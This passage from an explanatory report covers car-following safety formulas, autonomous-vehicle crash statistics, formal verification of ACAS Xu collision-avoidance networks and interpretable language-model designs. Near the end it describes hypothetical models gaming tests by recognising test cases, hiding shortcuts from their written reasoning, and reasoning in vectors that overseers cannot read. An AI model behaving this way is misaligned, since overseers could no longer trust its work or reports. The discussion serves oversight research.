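or zero if this is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *u* the speed of the car in front, *ρ* the response time, *a* the acceleration during that time, *b* the minimum braking of the car behind and *B* the maximum braking of the car in front.

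Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with *ρ* = 1 second, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The car behind covers 21 metres before it starts braking and another 60.5 while it brakes. The car in front needs 25 metres to stop. The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

Before release, engineers can prove that a car that keeps this distance will not hit the one in front, as long as the assumptions hold. The researchers extended the proof to traffic in general, showing that no collisions would occur if every road user obeyed the rules. After a crash, investigators can put the recorded speeds and distances into the formula to work out who broke the rule first. Neither the proof nor the investigation requires anyone to understand the network that proposed the manoeuvre.

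The guarantee depends heavily on constants that the designers choose. If they assume that their own car will always brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance falls to about 26 metres, which lets more cars onto the road but is dangerous when the surface is wet. The formula also needs the position of the car in front, so if the perception software misses that car, the rule permits the manoeuvre even though the proof is correct.

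### Crash rates

Waymo has the best-studied safety record. A 2024 comparison by Kusano and colleagues, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human benchmarks and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. A larger peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found the biggest improvement at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark.

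Human drivers' older cars could explain part of such results. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles tested this by also comparing Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver assistance. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

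The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group, published an independent study in July 2026. It covered 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, when companies had to report even minor crashes of automated cars. Because people leave about half of their own crashes unreported, the researchers kept only those that a person would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% below the human rate. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. This is good evidence that Waymo's taxis crash less often than people do in the same places, although the researchers had to judge which crashes to keep.

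No study of similar quality exists for Tesla's single network. Tesla publishes its own comparison, but Reuters found several invalid comparisons in it (Carrier Management, 2026). Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters called the result misleading marketing. The safety researcher Philip Koopman notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla's "US average" represents cars more than 12 years old, many of which lack modern safety features.

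The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, is investigating how FSD behaves when sun glare, dust or fog impairs its cameras. It upgraded the investigation in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency suspects that limits in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

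This investigation is weak evidence against end-to-end networks. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before Tesla released its single network to customers, so the older software was driving. Tesla had also begun removing radar from its cars in 2021, and a modular system with the same blinded cameras might have missed the same vehicles. Another open investigation, which CBT News mentions, concerns cars running red lights with FSD engaged. It may be more relevant to architecture, because an explicit check against traffic laws could stop a car at a red light that its software had detected.

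### Why the records cannot settle it

Waymo's taxis and Tesla's customer cars differ in much more than the design of their software.

| | Waymo's driverless taxis | Tesla's FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar | Cameras |
| Detailed maps | Yes | No |
| Where it drives | Chosen cities | Most roads |
| Who must handle a failure | The software | A human driver |
| Mileage | Company publishes driverless miles | Miles with a driver supervising |

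Any of these could matter more than architecture. Location has a large effect, since Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Supervision can distort the comparison in either direction, because an alert driver prevents crashes the software would have caused, but a driver who trusts the software too much may react late. Other operators of driverless cars do not have to publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for them.

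A company's record also doesn't reflect a single design. The IIHS data end in 2024, and Waymo was replacing small modules with large networks while it drove those miles. By contrast, Song and colleagues could isolate the effect of the planned path because they flew the same drone on the same track and changed only the controller.

A car company could come close to this by loading two designs into identical taxis and assigning them to the same streets at random. If one design had Waymo's crash rate from the IIHS study and the other's rate were one-fifth lower, the company would have to drive each design about 135 million miles to have even a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The combined 270 million miles is roughly the total that Waymo had driven without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026.

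## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of a black box

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many situations, while test drives cover only those that arise during them. The best-studied example of such proofs for black-box models involves a set of small neural networks meant to stop drones from colliding with other aircraft. Researchers proved many properties of these networks in 2017, but five years later others found that the networks could still steer a drone into a collision.

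### A table too big for the aircraft

ACAS Xu is the drone version of Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, a family of systems that tell aircraft how to avoid each other. Its inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft are at the same height, and the system's own previous advice. It has five outputs: a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

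Engineers computed the advice from an explicit model of how encounters develop, and built a table with a score for every advisory in every situation. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries where the scores changed smoothly left 120 million situations and 600 million scores, which still took up over 2 gigabytes. An ordinary computer could easily hold that, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, and the data had to be smaller than about 120 megabytes to fit on the older certified hardware.

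Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network, with about 600,000 parameters, to reproduce the table of advisory scores. Its preferred advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of situations, while decision trees of up to 100 megabytes differed in more than 6%. The best and second-best scores are often close, so a small error can change the advice. When trained with ordinary squared error, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues raised this to 90–94% by penalising errors more heavily if the errors pushed the scores towards a different advisory.

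The network took 50 times as long to run as the table, so the engineers replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to reach the same height. Only one of these runs at a time. In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of small networks had 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table. Part of the problem was a penalty in the table that switched on abruptly, which a smooth network reproduces badly. The engineers knew the formula for this penalty, so they removed it from the training data and added it back to the network's output, which makes the result slightly grey-box. After this and one more correction to the training, the rate was 1.45, about the same as the table's. The networks reversed the direction of a turn in 3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table.

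### Proof by cases

A computer can check every entry in the table, but a network accepts too many combinations of distances, angles and speeds to check one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that can check every input in a given range.

The method depends on the simple units inside these networks, called ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and outputs the sum; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Fixing which units are active reduces the whole network to a linear formula. Linear programming, a standard technique, can then determine whether any input in the range produces a forbidden output.

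Suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and two units:

*y* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) + max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

An engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. There are four cases.

| First unit | Second unit | *y* | Largest value of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Active | Active | 2*x*₁ − 1 | 1 |

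The output never exceeds 1 in any of them, so the property holds for every input. A quicker method would bound each unit separately. Each can reach 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. Many fast verification tools use more refined bounds of this kind. These tools are sound but incomplete, meaning they never prove a false property but may fail to prove a true one.

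A third unit could be active or inactive in each of the four cases, making eight, and *n* units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. The ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues checked had 300 units each, which allows up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every network.

Reluplex avoids most of the cases. It searches for an input that breaks the property, and temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input. It repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing that unit five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take. If *x*₁ is at least 0.6 and *x*₂ at most 0.4, for example, the first unit above is always active, which halves the number of cases. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split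 about 10% of the units, the narrowed ranges determined which case applied to each of the others.

### What Reluplex proved

They checked ten properties, some on most of the 45 networks and some on only one.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores well if the intruder is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst choice in similar conditions | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
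| No "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| Consistent advice in a particular region (four properties) | Each proved for 1 network | 89 hours |
| No strong turn if the aircraft are far apart in height | Unfinished for 1 network | – |
| After a weak left turn, with a large difference in height, only "clear of conflict" or another weak left | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

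The 35 failures of the second property were harmless, because the property itself was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may acceptably rate "clear of conflict" worst if they have just advised a turn. The last failure was a real fault, because the network's output did not match the table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

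Katz and colleagues used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. They kept the rounding errors small but acknowledged that this did not fully guarantee the proofs were correct. Even so, the results confirm that a model can be verifiable without being transparent.

### Collisions the checks missed

All these properties concern a single output at a single moment. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of outputs and on how far the aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore joined the networks to equations for the drone's motion:

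d*x*/d*t* = *v* cos θ

d*y*/d*t* = *v* sin θ

dθ/d*t* = *u*

Here *x* and *y* are the drone's position, *v* its speed and θ its heading. The network's advice, which can change every second, sets the turn rate *u* to −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Closed-loop verification means checking a controller together with the thing it controls.

Bak and Tran made the networks' task easy by assuming that the sensors were perfect, the drone responded to commands immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They counted it as a collision if the aircraft were at the same height and within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally.

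They searched backwards from the collisions. For each one, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier under each possible advisory, and ran the networks to check whether they would have given that advisory there. They repeated this until no earlier position was possible or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, where the system is not yet active. To keep the number of positions finite, they rounded the networks' inputs. When they found a collision, they replayed it without rounding to check that it was real.

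The search usually found a real collision within a minute. In one encounter, the networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the drone was flying too slowly to get out of the way. In another, the intruder came from behind and the drone was already moving clear of its path, but the networks turned the drone back into that path. A rule such as "always turn if the intruder is straight ahead" would not have prevented either collision.

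Random testing could easily have missed some of these dangers. Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. A batch with both aircraft at the same height produced about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained no collisions.

They did prove safety in a narrower setting, with the drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covers only the version with rounded inputs. Rounding in effect turns the network back into a large table, which a computer can check entry by entry regardless of the network's design. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes shrinking the original table more directly, by storing it as a graph of yes-or-no questions instead of using a neural network.

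The collisions do not show that ACAS Xu makes flying more dangerous overall, since a system can prevent many collisions and still cause a few. Bak and Tran studied an early prototype. They also did not run the same search on the original table, so some of the faults may have existed before the compression.

This study needed explicit equations of motion, although the networks themselves could remain opaque. The proof of safety holds only if those equations describe the drone correctly and the intruder flies straight. The collisions the study found are less sensitive to these assumptions, because a real intruder may well fly straight, and a system that fails with perfect sensors is unlikely to be safe with poor ones.

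Replacing the equations with a learned model would weaken such a proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which one network controls a small drone and another models the drone's physics. Two tools settled all 80 checks of whether the controller keeps the drone stable, but those results apply to a real drone only as far as the second network models it accurately.

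### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can also leave a capable controller unverified and keep a simple, verified one ready to take over. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes this design, known as Simplex. The complex controller normally runs the system while a monitor keeps checking whether the simple one could still bring it back to safety. The simple controller takes over just before it would lose that ability. A safety proof has to cover the monitor, the simple controller and the physics of the system, but not the complex controller.

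The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, used on F-16 fighters since 2014, works in much the same way, with a human pilot as the complex controller. A computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a map of the terrain. If the path is about to come within a safety margin of the ground, the computer carries out the manoeuvre and then hands control back. The system does not need to predict what the pilot will do. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness.

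A rough calculation shows how much warning this takes. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 200 metres per second, 30 degrees below the horizontal, and needs 1.5 seconds to roll upright, losing 150 metres of height as it does. If it then pulls up with a net acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, it follows a circle with a radius of 200²/40 = 1,000 metres and loses another 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°) = 134 metres, so the computer must take over at least 284 metres above the ground. A much larger margin would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose, and they might switch the system off.

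This design needs a known safe action, enough warning to carry it out, and a small set of dangers the monitor can detect. Avoiding the ground meets these conditions well, because the ground doesn't move and pulling up is nearly always right. Avoiding another aircraft is harder. In Bak and Tran's examples, one turn came too late and another caused the collision, so turning away is not reliably safe. The right response depends on both aircraft's speeds and headings, which is why the original table was so large.

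A backup also protects only against the dangers its designers thought of. The ground-collision system does nothing about running out of fuel. An AI system that can write software or give advice on any subject poses many more dangers, and often a backup has no simple safe action to take, as pulling up is for an aircraft.

### How far proofs reach now

The ACAS Xu checks have become easy. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Each check had a 116-second limit, and many took only a few seconds. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours for each of its 41 proofs of the first property. Better methods account for much of the improvement, but the newer tools also used graphics processors.

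One of the three tools, Vibecheck, came second overall. Researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write it in about two months. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it, but eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

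The winning tool proved all 18 properties of the competition's largest network, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters, but each property concerned small changes to a single photograph. Two transformers that classify pictures were harder to verify, despite having fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The winning tool proved that tiny changes would not alter their answers for 123 of 200 pictures. Another tool reported 200 proofs, but pictures with known counterexamples had mostly been excluded, so the test would not reliably expose a tool that wrongly answered "proved".

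Designers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this may make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small pictures into ten classes. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel, classified 83.5% of pictures correctly, and a verification tool could prove the result robust for 66.0%. Another of the same type, trained to withstand changes four times as large, classified 57.2% correctly, and the tool could prove the result robust for 35.5%.

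Proof after training also differs from a guarantee built into a model's form, such as the slope limits in AspenTech's polymer controllers. If verification finds a fault, engineers have to retrain the network and check it again. The competition included 50 new checks on the ACAS Xu networks which, judging by their name, tested whether an output always moves in one direction as an input changes. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50.

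No one is close to fully verifying a large language model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a tool that can only query a model may have to try every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 10⁴⁷ inputs are possible at a length of only ten tokens. Tools that use the model's internal structure can do better, but so far only on small parts of a model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves limited properties of the attention mechanism, which controls how tokens influence each other, in the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Even a much faster tool would need a precise definition of a harmful answer, which is harder to write down than "within 500 feet".

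### Standards for learned systems in aircraft

Aviation regulators are still deciding what evidence to accept for machine learning. Engineers normally certify aircraft software by tracing it to written requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that machine learning instead infers complex functions from data.

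The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. Its main document, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, will guide the development of aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). According to The Air Current, the first version will cover only models that learned from labelled examples and no longer change after training. That description fits the ACAS Xu networks, which learned from the table's scores and then stayed fixed, but it excludes controllers that learned by trial and error, like the one in the drone races. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027.

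The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA has also drafted guidance on more advanced automation, where a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all. This guidance was still a proposal when EASA (2026) described its plans to Asian and Pacific regulators in September.

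Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposed rules start with systems that learn from data, with or without labels. EASA intends to add reinforcement learning, knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems later. If the agency classes grey-box models as hybrid, their designers may have to wait longer for European rules than those of pure black-box models.

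## Language models built to be readable

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is safe, so some researchers try to build models whose workings people can read. These researchers have no equivalent of the mass balance in a fermentation tank, because no known law determines how a text must continue. They add structure by restricting how the network computes, so that people can follow the computation. By the older definition, most of these models are black boxes, like the additive pneumonia model, because their form contains no knowledge of language.

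Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, argue that auditors and insurers will need models designed this way because they can't otherwise check what happens inside. Sengupta and colleagues accept that the restrictions reduce raw capacity somewhat, but do not measure by how much. Other researchers have measured part of this loss for three designs.

### Softmax linear units

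Most language models are transformers. These alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and layers of neurons, which process it. Ideally each neuron would respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several. One neuron in an image network, for example, responds to cat heads, paws and the fronts of cars. A likely reason is that the network has more things to represent than neurons, so it represents many of them as patterns across several neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

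Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage such patterns in models at Anthropic by changing one function. They multiplied the values in each layer of neurons by their softmax, which converts a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1 and gives the largest numbers most of the total:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*)

If one of four neurons has the value 4 and the others are at zero, the values hardly change. If all four have the value 1, each shrinks to 1/4. A concept therefore keeps most of its strength if it has its own neuron, but loses most of it if it is spread over several.

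On its own, this change made the models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the drop was larger for bigger models. To match an ordinary model, a designer would need a model about 1.4 to 2 times as large, and roughly that much more computation to train it on the same text. Elhage and colleagues then added a standard rescaling step after the new function. With this step, models of every size up to about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary ones between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

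To measure readability, the researchers judged 600 neurons without knowing which model each one came from. They spent a minute or two looking at the passages that activated a neuron most strongly, and passed it if a single rule explained at least 80% of them. Some of the neurons that passed were very specific, such as one that responded to numbers only when they were counts of people. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons passed in the versions built to be readable, compared with about 35% in the ordinary versions. In the largest model, the shares were 42% and 33%, but with only 60 neurons judged from each version, a difference that small could be chance.

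The rescaling step probably restored performance by allowing superposition again. It brings a layer's values to a standard overall size, so a pattern that the softmax had shrunk can grow again. One of the researchers examined a neuron for the words "left" and "right" and found that, after rescaling, its weaker responses were much more often to unrelated text. Elhage and colleagues warned that some features might now be harder to find than in an ordinary model, and that people who studied only the readable neurons could wrongly believe they had seen everything. They later lost confidence in their test too, because a neuron that responds to one thing when strongly active may respond to many when weakly active.

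### Networks with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections within language models. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. This hard constraint leaves each neuron with few enough connections for a person to trace.

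The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the circuit, the smallest part of the network that could still perform the task while everything else was held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

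The quotation-mark circuit has just nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. In a made-up example, a threshold of 0.15 would separate a nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens, which averages 0.2, from a flat list with one, which averages 0.1. But if the nested list grew to 40 tokens, its average would fall to 0.05 and the model would treat it as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this error, and tests confirmed it. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Few interpretability results have let researchers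 correctly predict a failure from a mechanism before seeing it.

Even so, a circuit that gives the right answer may not be the one the full model uses. The check fixes everything else at its average value, which changes the conditions in which the circuit works, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it is imperfect. A researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme replicated their main results in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, but also found evidence that the circuits misrepresent the models' real computations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits, with more favourable results. People could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones.

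Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better software could reduce this, but they expect sparse models never to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones. In the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers calls this inefficiency "terrible" and says the team accepts the downside of having to train a special model in return for clean circuits.

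Making a sparse model wider without adding nonzero weights made it both more capable and easier to read. But the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a year later the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still listed this as an obstacle. Even the understandable circuits each took a researcher about a day.

### A layer of named concepts

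A concept-bottleneck model makes its prediction through a list of concepts that people can name. Researchers first used the idea in classifiers. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) extended it to generating text, and *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) extended it to protein sequences, with over 700 concepts and up to 3 billion parameters. The protein models predicted sequences about as well as ordinary models. In general, though, a list of concepts may leave out information the task needs, as the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

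The largest example is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the start-up Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe using software to label over a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,000 concepts. A concept can be a topic, such as Mediterranean cuisine, or a style, such as sarcasm. Because people supply these concepts before training, Steerling is closer to a grey box than the other two designs.

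Most of Steerling is a transformer that turns the text into a vector *h*. Just before the model chooses a word, a concept module splits the vector into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

Here *k* is a weighted sum of the named concepts, *u* is a weighted sum of about 100,000 other concepts that the model learns on its own, and *ε* is the remainder. The last step is linear, so each candidate word's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. Suppose the word "goal" gets 3 points from the concept of football, 1 from news reports, 0.5 from *u* and 0.5 from *ε*. Removing the football concept just before this last step lowers the word's score from 5 to 2.

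The parts would add up exactly to *h* even if the module reported the wrong concepts, because *ε* is defined as the remainder. A forum post about the model, *Steerling-8B*, raises a similar worry that training a model to match concept labels could make it look readable without the concepts affecting its decisions. Guide Labs tries to prevent this by randomly removing part of *ε* during training, so that the model performs better if its predictions rely on the concepts. This makes the use of concepts a soft constraint. Removing *ε* entirely would have made it a hard one, but Madsen and colleagues kept *ε* because removing it reduced capability too much in their tests.

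They report that the concept module accounts for about 88% of the contributions to the model's predictions, but this figure counts *u* as well as *k*. In the example above, the module accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points, or 90%, and that share would be the same if the named concepts supplied 0.5 points and the model's own concepts supplied 4. Guide Labs has found readable meanings for some of the model's own concepts, such as British spelling, but the 88% figure does not show how much of a prediction people can follow.

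If the concepts drive the output, editing them should change what the model writes. At first, about a third of the concepts the researchers tried to strengthen never became active, no matter how strong the edit, so they trained the model to respond to edits. A second language model then scored the results from 0 to 2, and the edited text averaged 1.25 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for quality. Before the extra training, naming the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 and 1.59. Compared with prompting, editing made the concept more prominent but the writing worse, and the combined scores were almost equal.

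The table compares Steerling's average test scores with those of five ordinary models of similar size. Madsen and colleagues, who report the scores, estimate that the other models used between 2 and 16 times as much training computation.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
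| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling scores about 10% below the average of the other five models in the first column and 26% below it in the second, which uses a different set of tests. It's hard to say how much of this is due to the concepts, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. Smaller experiments isolated the effect of the concept module by training models with and without it. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module reduces performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow, but they don't estimate how many times more computation would make up for it. The smallest of these models are a poor guide to Steerling, because the concept module made up about 89% of their parameters, compared with 4% of Steerling's.

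The best direct estimate of the extra computation needed for equal performance is still the figure for weight-sparse models, 100 to 1,000 times. A less thorough kind of readability may require far less, since Steerling beat LLaMA2 with less computation. But Guide Labs has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because it built its Clarity platform on Steerling. It has released the model and its code, so others can check.

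### Which behaviour people can read

Overseers mainly want to know whether a model is deceiving them, what it is trying to achieve and whether it will help someone cause harm. Explaining how a model matches quotation marks is far from answering these questions. Commenting on leogao's (2025) forum announcement of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits. The circuits behind a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than the two neurons and two attention channels used to match quotation marks. Gao and colleagues accept that complex behaviour would produce very large circuits, and that some of it may have no simple description.

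Steerling's concepts cover a much wider range, but most of them describe what a text is about. If the model gave someone false tax advice, its list of concepts might correctly include taxation without indicating that the advice was false or why the model gave it. The library has some labels for tone and alignment. Labels can also be incomplete, and Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. The concept module comes after all the transformer's layers, so it can show that a concept influenced a word but not how the model arrived at that concept. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

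Topic labels may be enough for handling harmful requests. *Alignment Without Retraining* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes a method that identifies the concepts behind a harmful answer, then suppresses them while the model is running. Adebayo, Guide Labs' chief executive, says in the essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, revised 2026) that this cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than training on 10,000 labelled examples achieved. This is the most safety-relevant result for any of the three designs, although 29% would still be far too high for a public product.

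### Reasoning in words

Many language models now write out readable reasoning, a feature nobody designed for safety. Researchers found that models answer hard questions better if they first write out intermediate steps, and developers began training them to do so at length. Writing out steps helps partly because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it produces a token. To calculate for longer, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. If a problem is hard enough, some of the working has to pass through the text.

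Overseers can read the steps a model writes, or have software read them, while the model is working. If a model asked to repair a program writes that it will just make the program recognise the test cases, an overseer can step in at once. Someone who saw only the finished program pass its tests might not notice the problem. The model writes the steps because they improve its answers, so this transparency doesn't reduce its capability.

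However, the channel is only partly transparent. Madsen and colleagues point out that standard training does not force a model's stated reasoning to match its internal computation, so a model may reach an answer in one way and write a plausible account of another. The fixed number of layers limits how much a model can work out between tokens, but more capable models may be able to do more within that limit, which would leave less of their working in the text.

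Designers also have a reason to abandon text. Steerling chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,281, so each token carries at most about 17 bits of information. A hidden vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. A model that fed such vectors back into itself could pass on much more at each step and keep several possibilities open, whereas text commits it to one wording. It might reason faster or better, but overseers would have no text of its reasoning to read.

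Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative, even if the model keeps writing it in words. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever it writes about taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them. Anyone who judged the result by the written reasoning alone could greatly overestimate the improvement. The penalty on the heating network had a similar flaw, because it shrank the slopes that had the wrong sign without correcting the sign.

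### Reading ordinary models after training

After softmax linear units, Anthropic's researchers turned to interpreting ordinary models after training. If people could do this reliably, they would have little reason to accept a weaker or more expensive model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) left a small transformer unchanged and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the transformer's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features were readable. Researchers later used the method on much larger models and found features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for behaviour relevant to safety.

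Ordinary neurons may also be more useful for interpretation than the superposition argument suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a computation in an ordinary language model can be described with about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features, and they used this to trace circuits directly through the neurons. This weakens the case for redesigning the network, although a circuit with few neurons may still be hard for people to understand.

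Guide Labs' researchers argue that interpreting a model after training is unreliable in principle, because nothing in ordinary training makes its internal variables correspond to human concepts. They cite evidence that sparse autoencoders find different features when their training starts from different random values, and that partly random versions do about as well on some standard tests. The company has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the alternative, but others have found problems too. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested a related tool on a toy model whose workings the researchers knew. The tool could replace a chain of steps with one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers. For example, a language model might work out that Oslo is in Norway and then that Norway uses the krone, while the tool showed a direct link from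 Oslo to krone. An overseer who relied on that account would not know that changing what the model had stored about Norway could change the answer.

Some researchers combine the two approaches. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trains an existing model so that its attention layers use fewer connections, while aiming to keep its performance. In GPT-2, the sparse version's attention patterns matched the original's only to a limited extent, though reliably more than chance would predict. The simplified circuits therefore help explain the sparse version, which a company would have to deploy to benefit from them.

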